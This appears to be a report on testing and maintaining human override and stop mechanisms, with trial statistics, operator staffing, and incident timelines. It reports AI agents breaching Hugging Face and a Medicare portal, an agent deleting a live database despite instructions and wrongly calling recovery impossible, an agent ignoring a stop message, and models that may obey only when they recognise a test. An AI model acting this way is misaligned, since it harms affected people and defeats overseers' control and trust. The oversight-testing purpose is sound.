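The shortest test would reject about a quarter of mechanisms that are ten times better than required. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) calls the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of passing a bad one the consumer's risk. A longer test that allows one or two failures reduces the producer's risk without raising the consumer's.

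The company has to set the number of trials and the permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 because the table allows one failure there. Allowing this extension gives a mechanism that fails 1% of the time a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the company instead started again after each failed test, up to ten times, the chance would be about 40%. One failure in 299 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

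Engineers who fix the cause of a failure may restart the tests, but the earlier successes no longer count because they came from a different version of the system.

The supplier may also have adjusted the product to pass. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions this possibility and the option of making developers declare their settings in advance. For example, a supplier could limit each step an AI agent takes to one second so that it checks for a pause sooner, then lift the limit after the test because it slows the work. The test report should record the settings, and the customer should check that the delivered product uses the same ones.

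### Trials that resemble one another

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Closing the valve 299 times on one mild afternoon is weak evidence that it will close on a freezing night, because whatever made the first trial succeed probably also helped the other 298.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a test consists of groups of $m$ similar trials, and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group, then $n$ trials carry about as much information as

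$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests made up of variations on a few templates. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the test is worth about 29% of its nominal size.

In an override test with 30 situations and ten runs of each, the same correlation reduces the effective number of trials from 300 to about 158. If all the trials succeed, the company can claim a failure rate below 1.9%, not below 1%. Doubling either the runs per situation or the number of situations brings the total to 600 trials, but more runs raise the effective number only to 207, while more situations raise it to 316, which is enough to claim a failure rate below 1%.

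*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also finds diminishing returns from repeating the same test, and warns that the usual error margins can be too narrow for small test sets. The design effect is only a rough guide here, because statisticians devised it for averages and not for tests in which nothing fails.

The tester also can't calculate the correlation between failures from a test that had none, but the stopping times can help. If they are similar within each situation but differ between situations, the tester should assume that failures would cluster by situation too.

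The distribution of failures can affect how hard they are to repair. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Suppose an agent is tested ten times in each of 30 situations and ignores a pause command in 30 of the 300 trials. If all the failures occurred in three situations, the designer can examine those three. If the agent failed once in each situation, the fault is erratic and probably harder to repair.

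Companies often use a language model to grade large numbers of agent tests, but having it grade the same answer several times doesn't make the result much more trustworthy. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The payment service's records are better evidence of whether a refund went out after the agent was stopped.

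### Judging speed by the slowest stops

An average can hide a dangerous delay. Suppose that 290 of 299 stops take one second, but the other nine (3%) take 30 seconds because the agent is in the middle of a long operation. The average is 1.9 seconds. A tester who assumed that the times followed a normal distribution would wrongly conclude from the average and standard deviation that 99% of stops finish within about 13 seconds.

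Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, warn against assuming a normal distribution when there are few measurements. They describe an alternative that nuclear engineers use, Wilks' formula, which requires independent measurements but no particular distribution. The largest of $n$ measurements is an upper limit for a share $\gamma$ of all values, with confidence $\beta$, if $1-\gamma^n \ge \beta$. For 99% of values and 95% confidence, $n$ is again 299, so the tester can report the slowest of 299 stops as a limit that at least 99% of stops should meet. For the 90th percentile, which fits the full waterworks requirement, the slowest of 29 exercises is enough.

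A stop can take longer than the slowest one in the test. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise the method because repeating the test can easily produce a higher limit. If the test is run twice, with 299 stops each time, the second run has an even chance of containing the slowest stop overall. They suggest a sign test, which checks only whether each result is above or below the permitted limit.

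The simplest way to test an override that has a deadline is to count every late stop as a failure. The table of trials then applies directly. The tester should still keep the individual times, because a mechanism that always finishes just before the deadline could miss it once ageing slows it down.

### Missed and needless interventions

An operator can fail to intervene when she should, or intervene when she shouldn't. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A single accuracy figure can't measure that reduction, because it counts both kinds of mistake together.

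In a constructed example, the waterworks tests two versions of the operator's screen, each with 100 high chlorine readings. Of each 100, 20 are real overdoses and 80 are false readings. The last two rows assume one real overdose every two years and about four false readings a year, as in the earlier calculation.

| Result | Old screen | New screen with a loud alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real overdoses missed | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
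| Needless closures of the outlet | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Missed overdoses in service | One in 5 years | One in 20 years |
| Needless closures in service | One in 9 years | One in 14 months |

Operators were more accurate overall with the old screen, but they missed four times as many overdoses. If an automatic sensor independently catches nine of ten overdoses, overdosed water would reach the town once in 50 years with the old screen and once in 200 years with the new one. Only the new screen meets the company's limit, but it also leads to a needless closure in most years. Needless closures are dangerous too, so the requirement should set a separate limit for them. Taking a second water sample before closing the outlet might reduce them.

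An intervention counts as missed if it comes too late or is the wrong action, such as lowering the chlorine target instead of closing the outlet.

Two misses in 20 is an observed success rate of 90%, but with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as 28%. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%, the company would need to include 61 real overdoses in the test and see no more than two misses. Five operators would each face about 12 overdoses and would soon start to expect them.

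An operator's first response to an unexpected fault is the most realistic test result, because people react faster the second time. The supplier could collect first responses from operators at many water companies that use the same screen. A single plant will usually have to make a weaker claim about its staff and rely more on automatic protection.

The test should include only a few faults, hidden in long, uneventful shifts. ISO/IEC recommends testing a diverse group of users and notes that people with a technical background can learn a system faster. The engineers who built the operator's screen are the least suitable participants because they already know which number to look at.

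### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

An idle agent is easy to stop, so the tester has to try stopping the agent while it is busy and judge the result by the payment service's records. The table lists tests for the refund agent. The tests use copies of its services that can't move real money.

| Condition | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| During a tool call | Stops the agent after the payment service has received a refund but before it has replied | The refund goes out once or not at all, including after the agent resumes |
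| Under load | Stops it at two refunds per second, with a full queue and a slow login service | No payment after the deadline |
| After delegation | Stops it after it has passed claims to a second agent and scheduled a job for midnight | No payment from either, even after midnight |
| Lost connection to the operator | Cuts the link, then uses the separate route to stop payments | Payments stop within the deadline |
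| Lost connection to the payment service | Cuts the link, stops the agent, then restores the link | No stored refund goes out on reconnection |

Testing the stop at random moments may miss the worst one. Suppose the agent takes half a second to process each refund, and for one millisecond of that time it has paid the customer but not yet recorded the payment. If it is stopped during that millisecond, it will pay the customer again when it resumes. A tester who triggers 299 random stops would have only a 45% chance of hitting this gap at least once. The gap would hardly matter in normal operation, but it may last several seconds when the database is overloaded. The test software should therefore trigger the stop after the agent pays the customer and before it records the payment.

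For delegated work, it is hard to know when to stop watching, because the payment service may show no activity for hours before a scheduled job starts. The tester should keep watching until the last job she knows of is due and every lease has expired, and then compare the payments with the shop's records.

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the software holds irreversible external actions, such as sending a message, for approval. The tester should focus on the approval gate for these actions. She can give the agent a task that needs a refund, make the refund tool return an error, and check whether the agent moves money another way.

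### When a model recognises the test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models have been released since.

Whether a model can recognise a test matters for any part of the override that relies on its cooperation, such as an instruction to stop or a correction to its task. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and always obeys in those. Only about 60 of 299 successful trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 60 successes support only the claim that its failure rate in such cases is below about 5%. The tester also wouldn't know which 60 trials those were.

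More realistic tests are harder for the model to recognise. Invented customers called "Test User 1" and round sums of money reveal a test, so the shop could replay real claims from last month with the names changed. The tester can also run the same scenario with and without a sentence telling the model that it is being tested. If the model obeys the override more often with the sentence, the test results are not a reliable forecast of how it will behave in use. Finding no difference is only weakly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

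Test results for limits outside the model, such as a block at the payment service, don't depend on whether the model notices the test.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who checks compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act usually starts with a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a manual override item, under which the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control at any time. For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions about who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place and whether the overseers are adequately trained.

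Asking a company who is responsible for the override and whether its training is adequate is useful for finding gaps. If the company can't name the person responsible, it isn't ready to release the system, and no experiment is needed to establish that. But almost any company will say that its training is adequate, so that answer doesn't show whether the training works.

Langer and colleagues compare checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers catch errors. They point out that a longer checklist doesn't solve the problem, since one could always add more items about the overseer's skills or the length of her shift. Without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can later justify whatever it built as the best option.

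Langer and colleagues note that some duties are hard to test empirically because they have no clear right answer. Definitions of fairness conflict, for example, so testers can't always say whether an overseer should have overruled a decision. It is also hard to measure whether an overseer "understands" a system's limitations. Langer and colleagues add that a single study often isn't enough for reliable conclusions and that small companies may lack the staff to handle compliance at all.

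These problems are smaller when testing a stop than when testing oversight in general. Testers can agree on whether overdosed water left the tank, and a small company can afford to close a valve 299 times. It makes sense to use the checklist for roles and documents, repeated trials for the mechanism, and the more expensive tests with people for the few hazards where safety depends on somebody noticing the problem.

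The assessor should first ask for the requirement and the test plan, both dated before the first trial, to guard against justification after the fact. The plan should state the number of trials, the number of failures allowed, the deadline and what counts as a failure. She should then request the records of every trial, including those the company broke off or excluded, with the reason for each exclusion. A summary of 299 successes is weak evidence if the company excluded five failures as "test errors".

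The records should identify the versions of the model, its instructions, its permissions and the software around it, since a result applies only to the combination that the company tested. They should also show what the system did in response to each injected fault. The assessor should ask which faults the company left out, because she will usually learn more from an honest list of these than from more successful results. For the tests with operators, she needs to know who took part, what they knew beforehand, and how many interventions they missed or made needlessly.

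Finally, she should ask for a demonstration and choose the moment and the fault herself. If the stop fails, she has good reason to reread the records, although a single successful stop is almost no evidence against a 1% failure rate.

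## Keeping the override working in operation

The waterworks override may pass all 299 trials in March and fail in October. By then, deposits have slowed the valve, the supplier has updated the dosing software twice, and two of the five operators who took part in the exercises have left. The company has to keep checking that the controls work and that somebody is free to use them as long as the system runs.

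### How many operators a queue needs

People who supervise many AI systems at once often work through a queue of requests for help. For example, if three operators each need two minutes per request, together they can handle 90 requests an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, the operators are busy only two thirds of the time.

Some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at irregular intervals. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the share that wait and the mean wait. If $\lambda$ is the arrival rate, $s$ the mean handling time and $c$ the number of operators, the load $a = \lambda s$ is the number of operators the work would keep busy all the time. Then

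$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}, \qquad \text{mean wait} = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}\, s}{c-a}$$

In the example, $a$ is 2, so four in nine requests wait, and the mean wait over all requests is 53 seconds. The table shows other combinations.

| Requests per hour | Operators | Time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | One in ten waits longer than |
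|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 s | 3 min |
| 75 | 3 | 83% | 70% | 2.8 min | 8 min |
| 85 | 3 | 94% | 90% | 11 min | 26 min |
| 90 | 3 | 100% | All | Grows without limit | – |
| 85 | 4 | 71% | 44% | 45 s | 2.5 min |
| 60 | 2 | 100% | All | Grows without limit | – |

Increasing the load from 60 to 85 requests an hour makes the mean wait about twelve times as long, and adding a fourth operator brings it back below a minute. The last row, which is the easiest to overlook, shows what happens when one of the three operators goes to lunch. The other two can handle exactly 60 requests an hour, and the queue keeps growing until she returns.

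The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, that any operator can handle any request, that requests are taken in order of arrival, and that none drop out. It also gives long-run averages. A team that receives 85 requests an hour takes several hours to build up an 11-minute wait, so a short busy spell does less harm than the table suggests. But requests often share a cause, and then many arrive together.

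An urgent request shouldn't wait behind routine ones. If urgent requests are rare and go to the front of the queue, each waits only until an operator is free. That takes 36 seconds on average at 85 requests an hour, and 40 seconds even when all three operators are always busy. This works only if the software can identify which requests are urgent. Somebody also needs time to look for faults that no system has reported.

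### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Waymo said employees answered some of them late, which added to the congestion.

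On an ordinary day, one broken signal produces a few requests. The power cut knocked out many signals at once, so requests no longer arrived independently. If requests in the constructed example doubled to 120 an hour for one hour, the three operators would end that hour with a backlog of about 30. The last request in line would wait about 20 minutes, and clearing the backlog would take another hour after the rate fell back to 60.

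A car waiting for an answer also gets in the way of other cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A queue that serves requests in order of arrival can't prioritise those cars. An employee may approve a car that still can't move because the car blocking it is twentieth in the queue.

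Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo partly agreed. It said the disruption exposed limits in processes designed for an early stage of deployment, IoT Insider reports. A staffing plan should therefore set a limit, such as a fleet size or request rate, at which somebody has to redo the calculation. In the example, 75 requests an hour would be a sensible limit, because the wait is still under three minutes and there is time to find a fourth operator.

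Afterwards Waymo said it would update the cars' software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the update reduces the number of requests, it can help more than extra staff, since no company can keep enough people on call for the rarest surges. But it also means that cars make more decisions without a human check. The 7,000 crossings suggest that this is acceptable at dark signals, though the account of how well they went comes from Waymo.

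Fewer requests would also help when the mobile network fails, because adding employees doesn't help if they can't reach the car. Axios points out that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A useful rule would require a company to state how many simultaneous requests it can answer, and what its vehicles do when there are more.

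### Four times to record in every incident

Waiting times describe one part of an intervention. To compare whole incidents, an investigator needs to know when the harmful behaviour started, when somebody responsible detected it, when somebody decided to stop it, and when it stopped.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Decision | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 (New York time) | 9:30 a.m. | About 9:30 a.m. | Unknown | About 10:15 a.m. |
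| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, after the deletion | None possible | Deletion ran to completion |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, during the deletion | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 (UTC) | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | Unknown, 19 July | Began 19 July, 17:37 |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 (eastern Australian time) | 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | By 12 August at OpenAI; 11 September at the agency | 15 September, to close the portal | Agent's run: unknown; portal: 15 September, 6 p.m. |

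Knight Capital, an American broker, used a conventional program without machine learning to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician forgot one of eight servers when installing new code. Old code on that server then kept sending orders without checking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars.

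Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could have known earlier, because from 8:01 an internal system had sent 97 emails about the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

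The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no control enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in total, so at the average rate they would have passed that limit in about a second.

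An AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. Once the deletion had finished, there was nothing left to stop. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent's output had described this as impossible. Replit then announced that it would keep development databases separate from live ones.

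Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, had started deleting emails from her inbox. She noticed in time to save part of her data. She messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it. She had earlier told it to ask before acting, and she attributed the loss of that instruction to context compaction.

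### Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In its incident report, OpenAI dates the start of the relevant events to 8 July. Eleven and a half days later, a monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the response. The alert came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs five and a half hours later.

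Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before the alert at OpenAI. Its security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action in its systems came at 14:14 UTC that day, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own timeline by the Italian firm noze.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when the same kind of tool raised an alert about the same series of evaluations. On-call staff investigated and advised that stopping the run was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers these early signs, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Counted from 8 July, detection was by far the slowest step. But if the 27 June alert counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem before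 the breach and then took 22 days to decide to stop.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both changed how they alert staff. Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a severe signal will now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody had raised their priority. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour.

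In June, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed past model activity after the Hugging Face breach in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and that OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

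The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least 29 more to send the email. The agency closed the portal five and a half days after that.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted the agency could better handle the inbox, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked only once a day. The government set up a taskforce to review how it responds to AI-related incidents and is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The minister asked for the data to move to a newer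 platform. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, but it puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track, according to Tom's Hardware. Delaying publication may be prudent because an early announcement could help other attackers, but that risk does not justify delaying a private warning.

### What would have shown the weakness earlier

Each of these incidents had a different weak point, and in most of them a fairly simple indicator would have revealed it beforehand or within minutes.

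| Incident | Slowest known step | Stop that was missing or out of reach | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | From detection to halt | Automatic limit on the router | Orders sent for each customer order |
| Replit | Unknown | Block on deleting live data | Number of agents that can delete live data |
| OpenClaw | Unknown; probably reaching the stop | Stop that works from a phone | Time to reach the stop from wherever the user is |
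| Hugging Face | Detection, or the decision if counted from 27 June | One control that halts all related runs | Age of the oldest severe alert without an explanation |
| Medicare | Detection | Direct contact with the agency | Days between finding an incident and warning those affected |

Knight's indicator would have reacted fastest. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected the mismatch almost at once, and the SEC criticised the lack of such a control. The age of unexplained alerts is harder to use, since a large company has thousands of alerts and can't investigate them all. This indicator should work if the company counts only severe alerts and pauses the system concerned when one remains unexplained past its time limit.

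A fast detector wouldn't have helped Yue much, because she already knew what was happening. Companies tend to buy more monitoring after an incident, even when detection wasn't the slowest step. The four times are an easy way to check whether they are spending on the right step.

A company can't estimate how often overrides fail from five incidents that became famous because they went badly. Successful stops rarely make the news, so the company has to collect records of them itself.

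### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it

Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for the cause while the firm lost 10 million dollars a minute. They should have disconnected the router first. Even if they had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the fault was real, waiting would have made sense only if the router earned more than a million dollars a minute.

Staff are unlikely to do this calculation under pressure, so the company has to settle the rule in advance. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so a rule like this would probably have led to a pause.

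OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. A page is useful only if the person who receives it acts, so the new decision rule may matter more than the better monitoring.

Thirty minutes to notify and another 30 to decide would be far too long for the refund agent, which could pay out 360,000 euros in that hour. The time limit has to be based on how quickly the system can cause harm.

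At any given moment, a named person should have the authority to stop the system. At the waterworks this is the operator on shift, and the roster should also name a deputy in case she is ill or doesn't answer. OpenAI is building infrastructure that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. An automatic stop like this is safer than a long list of deputies when a halt does little harm. The waterworks could use one for the dosing pump, but not for the tank outlet.

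The decision shouldn't rest with a research manager who will lose a week's work if the run stops.

The company should make a separate decision about whether to restart the system, based on conditions it has written down in advance. Repairing the fault is usually not enough. Staff should also be able to explain the behaviour that exposed the fault, and should have repeated the relevant tests on the repaired system. Returning to an older version is also a change, as Knight found when it removed the new code.

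### Drills and records

The SEC notes that Knight's first review of its controls mostly listed them and confirmed that they functioned as intended. The review did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A drill tests this by making people respond to a fault.

*Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, recommends measuring how quickly key staff respond to a critical incident, including outside working hours. A good drill for the waterworks would repeat the full pre-release exercise unannounced, at three on a Sunday morning. The company running the drill would record the same four times that it records in a real incident. In one drill a year, the person meant to answer the telephone should deliberately not answer.

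Drills add slowly to the evidence from pre-release tests. At one drill a month, the company would need two years and five months to complete the 29 successful drills that support a claim of 90% reliability. By then some of the staff will have changed, so the claim can never be much stronger than the latest year's results support.

The company should record every intervention, including needless and late ones, with the four times, who acted, what that person knew and what happened next. It should also record each decision not to intervene. The decision of 27 June at OpenAI turned out to matter more than most stops, and a reviewer who looked only at stops would have missed it.

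Somebody then has to compare the records. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars because one of its trading desks kept using test data after an exercise. The company fixed the problem but didn't ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013), much less than it lost in another incident ten months after the first.

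### Testing again, on a schedule and after each change

A stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the mechanism breaks silently at an average rate $r$, and staff test it at intervals of $T$ and repair it at once if it has failed. A break occurs on average halfway between two tests, so if breaks are rare, the stop's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{rT}{2}$$

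If the waterworks valve seizes once in ten years on average and staff test it once a year, the stop will be broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%. To keep it below 1%, staff have to test the valve at least every ten weeks. This assumes that the test finds every fault and doesn't wear the valve out.

Scheduled tests are enough for a valve, but software can change between them. In 2005, Knight moved a function that counted completed trades and didn't retest the old code that relied on it, and the fault remained for seven years. The SEC also concluded that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the forgotten server. A company should therefore compare the software installed on each machine with the version it tested.

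It is better to link each kind of change to the tests it could invalidate than to repeat every test after every update. Repeating them all would be expensive and mostly pointless, since a new language model, for example, doesn't affect how a valve closes.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new system prompt | Obedience to pauses and corrections; search for ways round the approval gate |
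| New tool or wider permissions | Approval gate; stop during a call to the new tool |
| New login, certificate or firewall rule | Every remote stop, with the normal staff accounts |
| New screen or alarm | Exercises with operators |
| New staff or a smaller crew | Drill with the minimum night crew |
| More agents or vehicles | Staffing calculation; stop under full load |

Software tests are easy to repeat. If stopping and restarting a test copy of the refund agent takes one minute, 299 trials take about five hours, so the shop can run them overnight before each update. The shop should then update one agent and stop it in live operation before updating the rest.

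A deployer that uses a hosted model may not know when the provider changes it. The contract should require notice of each change, or let the deployer stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. A few automatic test stops a day would help catch any change the deployer wasn't told about.

### When a developer pauses its own work

A company can also stop a whole line of research. This organisation-level override has the same parts as a machine-level one, including a settling time and a restart.

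OpenAI's first pause in July 2026 worked, but it ended too early. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. About a day later, agents had access to the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew of, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the earlier signals.

The second pause went much further. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July stopped all training and inference for the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version, the last known to be running. A developer that wants to pause faster needs a complete list of where its models are running, and OpenAI is developing tools that find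 and halt evaluations across the company.

OpenAI also made the second restart harder. It considers each piece of work separately, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review, and it did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume. That way, one repair that seems to work is not enough to restart everything.

The financial cost of these pauses is unknown. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so stopping it probably cost less than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra two months later. But OpenAI uses cyber evaluations to learn what its models can do and to design safeguards, so each week without the evaluations also delays this work. Before a pause, a developer should decide which safety tests it will keep running and have a more tightly isolated environment ready for them.
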